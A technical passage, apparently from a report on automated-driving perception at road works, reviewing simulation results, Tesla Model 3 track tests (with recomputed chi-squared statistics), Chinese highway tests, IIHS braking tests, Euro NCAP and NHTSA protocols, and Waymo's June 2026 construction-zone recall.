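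The closed-loop results compare two versions of BoundaryFormer++ with SimLingo, a driving model that uses language, and TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar. Neither SimLingo nor TransFuser++ was trained on the new work zones. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor between 0 and 1, so a car that completes 90 percent with a factor of 0.6 scores 54.

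| Planner | Driving score | Route completed | Faultless routes, of 228 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundaryFormer++, camera and lidar | 64.5 | 87.1% | 76 | 47 |
| BoundaryFormer++, camera | 62.8 | 87.5% | 69 | 47 |
| SimLingo | 60.5 | 74.1% | 87 | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.0 | 49.4% | 3 | 261 |

BoundaryFormer++ had the best driving score, but SimLingo completed more routes without a fault. The difference in score is also too small to show which is better. In an analysis of 64 layouts, the lidar version of BoundaryFormer++ led SimLingo by 5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.9 to +13.0.

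Which system did better depended on the manoeuvre. On routes where the car had to merge, go around the roadworks and return, the lidar version had 29 collisions and SimLingo had 47. On simpler lane changes and merges, SimLingo drove 34 of 85 routes faultlessly and the lidar version drove 17.

Some of the difference in collisions may come from how the systems control speed rather than how they perceive the work zone. Both versions of BoundaryFormer++, including the one labelled "camera", use an extra lidar to slow or stop the car when something is in front of it, while SimLingo and TransFuser++ kept their own speed controls. BoundaryFormer++ drove at no more than about 20 mph, so the results do not cover a motorway taper at 65 mph.

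Familiar roads helped here, as they did in the tests of road edges. In Town10, one of the two training towns, the lidar version had no collisions on 48 routes, though it drove only 15 of them faultlessly. Two towns outside the training set accounted for 77 percent of the collisions. In some of the failures there, the car had left its route before it reached the cones.

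## Testing production cars on a closed track

On a closed track, testers can observe how a complete production car responds to real cones without endangering road workers or other traffic. They control the layout and can repeat it, but they often see only what the car does and what its screen displays.

Bauchwitz and Cummings ran closed-track tests of production cars at Duke University, reported in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020). In March 2020 they rented three 2018 Tesla Model 3s from private owners in North Carolina. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The software tested is now more than six years old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current Tesla performs. The method is still instructive because the researchers repeated each test in several nominally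 identical cars and published the counts.

### Four tests in three cars

One person drove in every test, always in daylight, and locked and restarted the car before each run. Three of the tests took place on a track 40 feet wide, with dashed white lines marking three 13-foot lanes.

The lane-shift test imitated a work zone. The car drove in the right-hand lane at 25 mph with Autopilot on. After 200 feet, a solid yellow line led into the centre lane, across old white lines that were still visible. Ninety feet farther, seven cones closed the right-hand lane. Autopilot was not meant for work zones, so Bauchwitz and Cummings expected every car to alert the driver immediately and steer around the cones.

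In the lane-departure test, Autopilot was off and cruise control held the car at 35 mph. The driver nudged the steering wheel about 4 degrees, so that the car drifted towards the edge of the track, and then did not steer again. Each car's lane-departure assistance was on and should have steered it back.

The curve test began on a straight, marked stretch of track at 35 mph with Autopilot on. The markings then ended, and the track turned through two sharp bends of about 120 and 190 degrees. The driver ignored every alert until the car stopped.

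The fourth test was run on 5.2-mile stretches of interstate at 70 mph and measured how often Autopilot prompted the driver to put their hands on the wheel. If the car drove unsafely or Autopilot shut off, the driver finished the run manually.

| Result | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane shift: avoided all cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lane shift: alerted the driver | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
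| Lane departure: neither alert nor steering | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Curve: held the road and stopped safely | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Highway: run ended early | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The cars gave no alert in 14 of the 30 lane-shift runs (47 percent). In half of the 28 valid lane-departure runs, they neither alerted the driver nor steered, and they steered back in 21 percent.

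### What the lane-shift test measured

Bauchwitz and Cummings could not tell whether Cars 1 and 3 followed the yellow line or the cones. Electrek (2019) described a video of Autopilot's internal output in a construction zone, where the system fitted its drivable area to the cones and not to the painted lines. But John (2019), in *See what a Tesla sees as it drives through a construction zone*, reported that cones appeared on the display only in cars with Tesla's newer computer. Car 2 was the only one of the three Duke cars with the newer chip, and it never steered around the cones.

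Tesla's release notes, quoted by Electrek, linked the car's response to cones with Navigate on Autopilot, a feature the Duke researchers had turned off. Cars 1 and 3 may therefore have followed the yellow line, or avoided the cones as obstacles without identifying them as cones. A few runs with the line but no cones would have helped settle this.

The layout also differed from a normal work zone. FHWA's formula gives a taper of about 135 feet for a 13-foot lane at 25 mph. The yellow line was almost that long, but the cones filled only the last 40 feet. They stood about 7 feet apart, while FHWA allows gaps of 25 feet at that speed. The close spacing made the row easier to perceive as a single barrier than a standard taper, so avoiding it is weak evidence that a car can handle widely spaced cones.

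The counts do not support Bauchwitz and Cummings's treatment of an alert as a sign that the car had detected the cones. Cars 1 and 3 avoided the cones in seven runs without giving an alert, and Car 2 gave an alert in three runs but did not steer away. The alerts also came as the cars reached the cones. At 25 mph a car passes the 40-foot row in 1.1 seconds, so a distracted driver would have had almost no time to respond.

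Cummings and colleagues reported in a 2022 follow-up that in many of the earlier runs the car detected and labelled a cone but took no action, while in many others it did not recognise the cone at all. If so, some failures occurred at recognition and others at a later stage. The 2020 report cannot confirm this because it does not record which cones appeared on the screen in each run.

### Why Car 2 may have failed

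Car 2 had a newer computer, all-wheel drive and a different acceleration setting. It also had a later software version, installed the evening before its tests began. The report's text and appendix differ on which versions the other two cars ran, but in both, neither car ran Car 2's version on the track. The owner said the car had behaved similarly under earlier software for an hour or two after fast charging, and the researchers had fast-charged it about an hour before the track tests.

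On an ordinary highway, Car 2 also swung from side to side in its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strips, and seven of its ten highway runs ended because of unsafe driving. A car that cannot stay in its lane on an interstate may fail a lane shift for reasons unrelated to cones. One possible reason is a badly calibrated camera, which Cummings and colleagues suggested in 2022 to explain differences between the cars in their follow-up. However, Car 2 stayed on the road through the sharp bends in all ten curve runs, which makes a simple steering or camera fault less likely.

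Bauchwitz and Cummings suggest that over-the-air software updates may introduce hidden faults. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because no car in their study drove the same test before and after an update.

### Why a missed intervention may not mean an unseen edge

Autosteer steers continuously, while lane-departure assistance, with Autopilot off, has to determine whether the driver is leaving the lane by mistake. If the system does nothing, it may have missed the edge, or it may have detected the edge but treated the nudge as deliberate steering. The car may also not have moved far enough out to trigger a response.

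The curve test gives some reason to think the cars could detect the edge. With Autopilot on, the same three cars followed unmarked asphalt on the same track in all 30 runs, so they could locate the drivable surface without paint. The comparison is imperfect because the tests used different parts of the track, and in the departure test the cars generally faced the sun.

The nudges also varied from 0.7 to 7.9 degrees. Bauchwitz and Cummings found no link between the size of the nudge and the outcome, but with only 28 runs they could have missed a moderate one. The track's three 13-foot lanes fill 39 of its 40 feet, so the outer lane ended about where the asphalt did. Even a successful intervention would not have shown whether the car detected the edge of the lane or the edge of the pavement.

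### Late alerts in the curve test

The first alert in each curve run came at one of three places along the unmarked track. The table gives the number of runs for each place and the average distance from the start of the first bend.

| First alert | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After about 120 feet | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| After about 670 feet | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| After about 1,250 feet | 1 | 5 | 4 |

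Bauchwitz and Cummings report that 30 percent of the runs went a quarter of a mile before any alert, but their counts give 10 of 30, or 33 percent. At 35 mph, a car takes about 24 seconds to travel 1,250 feet. According to the Tesla documentation they cite, the car should request a takeover within 0.4 seconds, or about 21 feet, of losing the lane markings, but none of the cars did.

Car 2's results are the study's best evidence that a single car can behave inconsistently. Half of its alerts came very early and half very late, although the hardware, software and test day were the same. The variation was in when the alert sequence began. Once it had started, its timing was almost constant in all three cars, with about 10 seconds between the first and second stages and usually 5 between the second and third.

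Bauchwitz and Cummings suspected that sunlight had triggered Car 2's early alerts. Sky brightness averaged 178 on a scale of 0 to 255 in those runs and 163 in the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Each car had its own track day, so differences in weather were mixed up with differences between cars, and the camera's automatic exposure hid some of the variation in light.

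The ten latest alerts all came within 15 feet of each other, or 0.3 seconds of driving. Since the driver always engaged Autopilot at the same place and speed, the trigger could have been either a particular point on the track or a fixed time after engagement, about 28 seconds. The first message was the same as the routine reminder to keep hands on the wheel, but by Tesla's published schedule that reminder should appear after about 52 seconds at 35 mph, so it is not an obvious explanation. Engaging Autopilot 100 feet later in some runs would have shown whether time or place triggered the alerts, because only alerts triggered by time would also have come 100 feet later.

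### Recomputing the statistics

Bauchwitz and Cummings used the chi-squared test to compare the cars. It measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if all the cars behaved alike:

χ² = sum of (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

Here *O* is an observed count and *E* the expected one. In the lane-shift test, 20 of 30 runs avoided the cones, so each car would be expected to avoid them 6.67 times and fail 3.33 times. Cars 1 and 3 each contribute

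(10 − 6.67)² / 6.67 + (0 − 3.33)² / 3.33 = 5

and Car 2 contributes

(0 − 6.67)² / 6.67 + (10 − 3.33)² / 3.33 = 20

The chi-squared total is 30, but the report gives 130.017, which is impossible. With three cars and two outcomes, chi-squared cannot exceed the number of runs, which is 30 here, and it reaches that maximum only when knowing the car is enough to predict every result. Three of the other published values also differ from those calculated from the counts.

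| Comparison between cars | Published χ² | χ² from the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cones avoided | 130.0 | 30.0 |
| Alerts in the lane-shift test | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Outcomes in the lane-departure test | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Place of first alert in the curve test | 22.4 | 21.0 |
| Outcomes on the highway | 52.7 | 41.5 |

The lane-departure error looks like a slip in the table of counts. Of the 14 runs with some response, the table lists seven with an alert alone and seven with both an alert and steering. Swapping two of Car 1's counts changes the split to eight and six, which reproduces the published chi-squared exactly and matches the 21 percent (6 of 28) in the text.

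None of these corrections moves a result across the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. A larger problem is that the test assumes independent runs. Ten runs in one car share the same cameras, software and afternoon, so the tenth adds less information than a run in a new car would. A common approximation for the effective number of runs is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number per car, and *r* is the correlation between runs in the same car. If *r* is 0.5, the 30 runs are worth 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 5.5 independent ones. In the cone results each car did the same thing every time, so *r* is 1 and the 30 runs are worth only three.

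The right sample size therefore depends on whether the question is about these three cars or all 2018 Model 3s. If the runs were independent and the cars equally likely to fail, the chance of all ten failures falling in one car would be about 1 in 10 million, so car 2 clearly behaved differently from the other two that week. But only one of the three cars failed. Even if the three were a random sample of 2018 Model 3s, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that would fail runs from 0.8 to 91 percent.

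### What ten clean runs prove

Ten successes in ten runs look convincing, but a car that fails one run in ten has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of producing them. To find the highest failure rate *p* that *n* clean runs fail to exclude at 95 percent confidence, set the chance of *n* successes to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten runs, *p* is 0.26, so the perfect records of Cars 1 and 3 at the cones are each compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent.

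| Clean runs | Failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The 30 clean curve runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent if the runs are independent, and a higher rate if they are not. The formula also applies only to the tested conditions, so three thousand clean runs past the same seven cones on dry asphalt would provide almost no evidence about how the car handles drums in the rain.

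Track tests are much better at revealing common failures than at proving that failures are rare. A car that fails half the time will almost certainly fail at least once in ten runs. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which is impractical when a crew has to reset the cones by hand.

### The journal version's explanation

A journal version, *Safety Implications of Variability in Autonomous Driving Assist Alerting*, appeared in August 2022. In *Missy Cummings investigates Tesla (Aug 2022 IEEE)*, on a Tesla owners' forum, Dan D. quotes the article's explanation that it tested only Teslas because no other available car could perform all the scenarios. He also complains that the driving tests "hardly investigate very much", which is a fair criticism of their range, since each scenario had one layout and one speed.

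The journal version covers three scenarios instead of four. The paper calls it ironic that the cars sometimes did best in the difficult construction zone and worse at detecting a simple road departure. It suggests that a particular software version may have detected cones more easily than the edge of the road during a gradual drift. It also suggests that engineers may spend more effort on problems that look hard.

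Both explanations are reasonable. Cones are bright, upright and standardised, while an asphalt edge can be faint. But the 2020 report compared sharp curves, a difficult task that the cars handled well, with responding to obstacles, one of the easier tasks that they handled badly. The cone results can support either account, depending on whether one emphasises Cars 1 and 3 or Car 2.

The comparison between cones and edges also has the flaw described above, because Autopilot was steering in one test and off in the other. The results may differ because the tests used different functions of the car, rather than because the car had to detect different things. This also makes the tests weak evidence for Cummings's broader theory that learned vision is brittle.

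### Designing such a test now

The 2022 follow-up by Cummings and colleagues corrected several weaknesses in the earlier study. It tested six 2021 cars, three each of two unnamed models, and randomised the order of the track runs. It used a light sensor, a steering sensor and cameras with fixed exposure. Each car drove at 40 mph towards an inflatable pedestrian crossing the road, about 20 times with normal lane markings and 20 times with degraded ones.

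The three cars of Model B displayed the pedestrian in 122 of 123 runs and braked in 103. Again, one car differed from the other two. It displayed the pedestrian roughly 90 feet later on average and braked in only about 60 percent of its runs. Degraded markings had no apparent effect on braking. Recordings of the display showed that the cars had already recognised the pedestrian in many of the runs in which they failed to brake.

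The scenario in the follow-up also makes failures hard to interpret. The pedestrian started 20 feet left of the car's centreline when the car was 350 feet away, and moved right at 5 feet per second. When the car arrived six seconds later, the pedestrian would have been about 10 feet to the right and out of its way, so a car that predicted this correctly had no need to brake. The other model, Model A, gave no visible response in 120 runs, which Cummings and colleagues count as never detecting the pedestrian. But its display is described as showing only the car and lane markings, so it could have detected the pedestrian and not braked because no collision was predicted. A clearer test would use a soft target that the car would hit unless it responded.

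For a work zone, the most useful addition to the Duke design would be to vary the cues separately:

| Temporary line | Cones | What the runs would show |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Whether the car can hold an ordinary lane |
| Yes | No | Whether it follows temporary paint over old paint |
| No | Yes | Whether it responds to the cones alone |
| Yes | Yes | Whether it handles the complete layout |

Six cars driving each of the four layouts ten times would make 240 runs, about as many as Cummings and colleagues completed on the track. The first layout would have shown whether Car 2 had trouble with cones or with staying in its lane. The tapers should have the length and spacing that FHWA recommends for the test speed, and some runs should use drums.

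Speed needs to vary too. *Developing a Standardized Performance Evaluation of Vehicles with Automated Driving Features*, from Virginia Tech, is a useful model. Its lane-shift test combined three speeds, two sizes of shift and three following distances, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 54 runs per car. Three clean runs of one combination prove little, but the design gives 18 runs at each speed, which allows a fairer comparison between speeds.

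Lane-departure tests should include runs with automatic steering on and off, on a road where the painted edge and the end of the asphalt are several feet apart. A steering robot could apply the same nudge in every run. The starting point should vary in both kinds of test so that testers can tell whether the car is responding to the road or to elapsed time.

A software update can change how a car behaves between test days, so the test design has to account for updates. *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025) reports 148 tests of collision warnings and automatic braking in five Model 3s over four calendar years. To measure the effect of an update, a tester should run the same cars before and after it, and keep some cars on the old version to separate its effect from changes in the weather or the track. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the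 failure rate from 10 to 30 percent requires about 62 independent runs of each version, and more if runs in the same car are correlated.

Testers should fix the number of runs and the pass rule in advance, because otherwise they could stop after a good streak. Showing with 95 percent confidence that one car fails less than 10 percent of the time takes 29 runs without a failure, or 46 runs if the rule allows one failure. A claim about a whole model also depends on the number of cars tested. If ten randomly chosen cars are all free of a fault, up to 26 percent of the fleet could still have it, at the same confidence level.

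The manufacturer should, where possible, supply the recordings needed to trace each failure to one of the five stages. The tester should publish every run's result, along with the car, software version, time and light level. Bauchwitz and Cummings published enough of this information for a reader to find the impossible chi-squared value and calculate the correct one.

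## Other controlled tests and official test procedures

The Duke researchers repeated four scenarios many times in three cars. In July 2025, Dongchedi, a Chinese website for car buyers, tested 36 models in six highway scenarios, but ran each scenario only about once per car.

### The Dongchedi highway test

Dongchedi closed a real highway for several days for its test. According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), the location matters because some manufacturers restrict certain features to public highways, so their systems might not work fully on a test track. In most scenarios, other cars drove nearby, which limited the room to swerve.

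Two of the six scenarios involved roadworks. In the first, a construction zone closed the car's lane after a short lead-up, and the car had to merge. The second took place at night and added a parked truck that stuck out from the shoulder into the open lane. The other four scenarios were a stopped car revealed when the vehicle in front changed lanes, an unlit car across two lanes at night, an aggressive merge from a ramp, and a dummy boar crossing the road.

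According to the news site iChongqing, 47 percent of the cars avoided danger in the night roadworks scenario, which would be 17 of 36 if every model took part. The average pass rate over all highway and city scenarios was 35.74 percent. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X had the best highway results, each passing five of six scenarios. The Model X failed only at roadworks, where it drove into a zone that Electrek describes as well marked. The Model 3 passed both roadworks scenarios but hit the boar.

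The 216 crashes in Electrek's headline are just 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) counts 183 highway runs, many of which ended without a crash. Some cars dropped out because of damage. For some of the harder scenarios, Dongchedi kept only each brand's best model, so those pass rates come from a stronger group of cars.

Single runs are also a poor basis for ranking cars. If both Teslas had a five-in-six chance of passing any scenario, their results would differ in a given scenario 28 percent of the time (2 × 5/6 × 1/6), or in 1.7 of six scenarios on average. They actually differed in two. Chance could also explain why the Aito M9, the brand's most advanced car, failed the night roadworks scenario while the cheaper M7 passed it.

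The test gives little information about causes because the video mainly shows what the cars did. Lu Guangquan of the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics told Dongchedi that learned systems collect experience but not the reasons behind it, and that explicit rules would provide stronger failsafes. When a stopped car appeared ahead of a Xiaomi SU7, the SU7 indicated that it was activating emergency braking, stopped slowing for a moment, then braked again too late. It had evidently detected something, so at least part of the failure came after detection. A car that hit the truck in the night roadworks scenario might likewise have identified the closure correctly.

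Dongchedi defended the test on July 24 after a backlash. KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests* reports that the company said people had misused the videos to spread false claims and that no car had passed every scenario. Chinese regulators repeated that drivers remain fully responsible when they use these systems. The results are good evidence that failures at roadworks were common among Chinese-market cars in 2025, but weak evidence about which car to buy.

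In a larger test series, also in 2025, the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute tested more than 40 models in over 50 highway and city situations. The institute concluded that driver assistance in China had improved significantly overall, according to GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025). The systems could still be weak at lane closures despite this overall improvement, so an assessor would need the roadworks results separately.

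### Finding one line and choosing between two

*Pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025) summarises a study by Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT) of how the properties of road markings affect lane keeping. Researchers made field observations at several locations, by day and at night, to support new guidance on markings.

An agency can learn from such work which lines a camera detects reliably, but not whether a system would follow a temporary line over an old one. A test of orange or yellow temporary markings should therefore leave some old lines in place and record how often the camera detects each line and which line the car follows.

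### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Road workers wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested whether such material also helps automatic emergency braking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) used three 2023 SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing at a crosswalk from the near or far side of the road.

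The researchers dressed the dummy in black, in white, in black with a reflective running jacket, or in black with 3 cm reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in those places help people recognise human movement. The researchers also set the street lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux; FHWA recommends 20 lux at crosswalks. The table gives the average speed reduction before impact, with low beams and no street lighting. A reduction of 100 percent means the car stopped in time.

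| Clothing | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Under street lighting at 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by 84 percent for the dummy in plain black but still did not slow for the dummy with strips. The Honda also began to respond to black and white clothing under street lights, but never to the jacket or the strips. Across all 167 runs, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of its runs, the Mazda in 88 percent and the Subaru in 2 percent.

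Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate segments instead of a complete person. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers had no access to the networks' outputs. The Subaru's near-perfect record shows that production hardware could already handle the strips in 2023.

IIHS warned of a risk to road workers in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), but the test dummy did not wear a road worker's outfit. Work clothing usually has reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which might preserve the outline of the body. Kidd and Spivey leave that question to future research. They also did not place the dummy among cones or work vehicles, and they made only about two runs for each car in each condition. The test is strong evidence that clothing can stop some cars from responding, but it only suggests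 a risk in work zones.

Testing organisations use dummies built to a standard specification, and Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for that appearance. They recommend varying the dummies' clothing, which would make this harder. Tests that use standard cones and standard grass verges carry the same risk.

### Two earlier US test series

IIHS (2018) drove five cars with adaptive cruise control and active lane keeping over three curves and three hills on public roads, up to six times each. The cars are now eight years old or more, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows how many valid runs each car completed within its lane.

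| Car | Curves | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| BMW 5 series | 3 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
| Mercedes-Benz E-Class | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Tesla Model S | 17 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Volvo S90 | 9 of 17 | 9 of 16 |

Hills are a useful test because the lane lines beyond a crest briefly disappear from view. The Model S often swerved left and right until it found its lane again, while the E-Class kept steering smoothly. The Model S followed curves almost perfectly, so doing well with visible lines did not predict how a car would behave when they disappeared.

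The Model 3 slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, seven of them at tree shadows. In IIHS track tests, all five cars braked for a stationary target with cruise control on, but on public roads every model except the Model 3 failed at least once to respond to a stopped vehicle.

The Virginia Tech study, *Developing a Standardized Performance Evaluation of Vehicles with Automated Driving Features*, tested conditions closer to those in a work zone. It used seven cars from model years 2015 to 2018. Besides the lane shift described earlier, it included an obstruction test, with a single barrel or a soft dummy car partly in the lane. The cars approached at 25, 35 and 45 mph, with three following distances and three repeats, which also gives 54 runs per car.

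Observers scored whether each car did nothing, gave an alert, tried to reduce the danger or avoided the obstacle. Performance varied considerably between manufacturers and between repeated runs of the same model, as in the Duke tests. The barrels in the lane shift stood about 10 feet apart, although FHWA allows 45 feet at 45 mph. Like the Duke cones, they formed a much denser line than those in many real work zones.

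### Euro NCAP's road-edge test

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, tests an unintended drift off the road. The current version is Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026), version 1.2 of July 2026. It tests emergency lane keeping, a function that must be on at the start of every journey and steers only when the car is about to leave its lane. The procedure has four main steps:

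1. The laboratory switches lane centring off and leaves on only the systems that are on by default. The driver-monitoring system must not have classified the driver as attentive or inattentive.
2. The car drives straight at 50 to 100 km/h in a lane 3.5 to 3.7 m wide. The road edge is on the passenger side and consists of grass, gravel or both.
3. A robot or a driver steers gently until the car drifts towards the edge at 0.2 to 0.7 m/s, then stops steering before the system is due to respond.
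4. The car has to turn back before the outside of its tyre is more than 0.1 m beyond the road edge.

The second half of step 1 reduces an ambiguity in the Duke departure test, where a car might have treated the driver's nudge as deliberate. Under Euro NCAP's rules, a car that earns points for adapting to the driver's attention may relax its lane keeping when the driver is attentive, but not at a road edge.

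The manoeuvre itself is easy. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m on each side. Drifting at 0.5 m/s, it reaches the edge in 1.7 seconds and the limit 0.2 seconds later. The steady sideways acceleration needed to stop the drift is

*a* = *v*² / (2*s*)

where *v* is the drift speed and *s* is the sideways distance left. Suppose the network first detects the edge only 20 m ahead, and the car starts to correct when the point where it would exceed the limit comes into range. At 80 km/h, 20 m takes 0.9 seconds, so *s* is 0.45 m and *a* is about 0.28 m/s². That is roughly a quarter of the acceleration in an ordinary lane change. A network with a range of 20 m can therefore pass this test, but the same range would be useless for merging before a highway closure.

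The track conditions also remove most things that hide or imitate an edge. The surface must be dry and free of large cracks, with no strong shadows, and the car may not drive towards or away from direct sun. A laboratory can use only a grass verge, although gravel is usually harder to tell from asphalt. If a layout includes an edge line, the line is 20 to 30 cm inside the road edge, so a car could pass the test by reacting to the paint alone. The specified road edge does not include curbs, barriers or drop-offs.

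Manufacturers first predict a pass or fail for each combination of speed and drift rate. Euro NCAP then randomly picks three standard combinations and two more demanding ones from the predicted passes. The laboratory normally drives road-edge tests only up to 80 km/h, and the manufacturer supplies simulation or track data for higher speeds. If the manufacturer's predictions are not supported by simulation, passing all three standard tests earns the full score, passing two earns 67 percent and passing one earns nothing. A car that randomly fails one run in five has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of passing all three standard tests.

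Euro NCAP treats darkness, glare, bad weather and different kinds of road edge as "robustness layers". Manufacturers generally use data from real driving to show that their systems work in these conditions, though Euro NCAP may ask for a test at night or with a different kind of road edge. The road-edge test is worth 5 points: 4 for the standard range, 0.5 for the extended range and 0.5 for the four robustness layers, or 0.125 per layer.

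### Roadworks in Euro NCAP's assistance tests

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) covers roadworks mainly as information for the driver. A car can earn up to 0.5 points for showing variable speed limits, including those at roadworks, and up to 0.35 for sending and receiving messages about construction zones. It can receive these messages over a mobile network without detecting any cones. The two items together make up about 2 percent of the protocol's 40 points.

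In the steering test, the car is driven through an S-bend at 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h and earns one point for each speed at which it stays in its lane. The lane is fully marked, and the test never requires the car to leave it.

A separate grade for highway assistance systems does not count towards the star rating. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) calculates it as

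grade score = min(*VA*, *DE*) + *SB*

where *VA* is the score for vehicle assistance, *DE* the score for keeping the driver engaged and *SB* the score for safety backup, such as the response to a system failure. A car with 85, 70 and 75 points gets 70 + 75 = 145, which is "Good". Better steering would not raise that grade, because driver engagement limits the first term. This is a sensible rule for a system that needs supervision, but it also means that the grade is a poor measure of perception.

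### The US programme

The US equivalent, the New Car Assessment Program, is changing more slowly. In December 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided to add lane keeping assistance to its recommended technologies, which already included lane departure warning. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) scheduled the change for model year 2026 and did not yet introduce ratings for individual technologies. NHTSA's website uses check marks for recommended systems that meet its criteria, so buyers cannot see how far a system exceeded them.

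In September 2025, the agency postponed the change to model year 2027 (NHTSA, 2025). A further proposal, open for public comment until October 16, 2026, would delay the planned crash-avoidance rating by a year (PolicyRisk, *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*).

One of the programme's braking tests uses roadworks equipment. The car crosses a steel trench plate, the kind that crews lay over an excavation, at 80 km/h and must not brake harder than 0.25 g. The test checks for false alarms, so a car that cannot recognise a lane closure could pass it.

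### A car that passes and still hits the drums

A hypothetical car's network detects painted lines and, in daylight, the border between asphalt and grass, but no other edges and no work-zone devices. The car could still earn 4.5 out of 5 points on Euro NCAP's road-edge test, with all 4 standard points and 0.5 extended points. It could also stay in its lane at every speed in the S-bend and earn all 4 points there.

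On a country road with no paint and a gravel shoulder, the same network detects no edge. If the car drifts at 0.5 m/s from the middle of a 3.6 m lane and nothing corrects it, it leaves the asphalt after 1.7 seconds.

In this example, the car is travelling at 65 mph in the right-hand lane of a highway, with lane centring on and the old lines still visible. A crew has closed the 12-foot lane with the 13-drum taper described earlier. The first drum stands on the right-hand line, and each later drum is 65 feet farther along the road and one foot farther into the lane. The car is 6.2 feet wide and stays centred, as it did in the S-bend, so there are 2.9 feet between its right side and the right-hand line.

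Each drum extends 0.75 feet to either side of its centre, so the third drum reaches 2.75 feet into the lane, and the car misses it by about 2 inches. The fourth reaches 3.75 feet, and the car hits it 195 feet into the taper, two seconds after passing the first drum, unless the driver intervenes or the emergency braking activates. Euro NCAP's cruise-control tests use cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and bicycles as targets, so a good result there is not evidence that the car will brake for a drum. Virginia Tech's test checks for this failure by placing a single barrel partly in the lane.

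## Judging failures on public roads

After a failure on a public road, the evidence is usually a video, a passenger's account or a short form from the manufacturer. To work out which of the five stages failed (sensing, recognition, relation, priority or action), an investigator can start by ruling out early stages that must have worked for the car to behave as it did. For example, a car that warns of an obstacle must have sensed something. If the car drives straight on without reacting, its behaviour doesn't rule out any stage.

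### The Waymo recall of June 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, described the defect behind its June recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on the standard form for reporting safety defects to NHTSA.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has put operational fixes in place |
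| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| June 16 to 29 | A software update reaches every car capable of driverless operation |
| June 25 | Freeway operations begin to resume |

The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo put the share with the defect at 100 percent, meaning that all of them ran the affected software, though they would not necessarily enter every closure they met.

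Waymo said a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Either or both reasons could therefore apply to any of the seven Bay Area cars. For the Phoenix events, Waymo mentioned only a failure to recognise the signs.

The first reason is a failure of priority. The second could be a failure of sensing, recognition or relation, since any of these can make a system miss a construction zone. The stated defect therefore covers four of the five stages.

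### What the recall report leaves out

Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in both the version that NHTSA received on June 17 and the amended version of July 2. The chronology doesn't identify the "other freeway hazards" or give the cars' speeds, the spacing of the cones or the number of cars that passed the same closures correctly. The total number of failures is also uncertain, because the listed events add up to 13 but Waymo refers to "other events" that it does not describe.

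Waymo began to resume freeway operations four days before the last car received the update, and it does not state that only updated cars took part. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a weak source that reposts news, reports that the return to freeways started in Phoenix on July 29. Both dates could be right if the cars first drove without passengers, but neither account confirms this.

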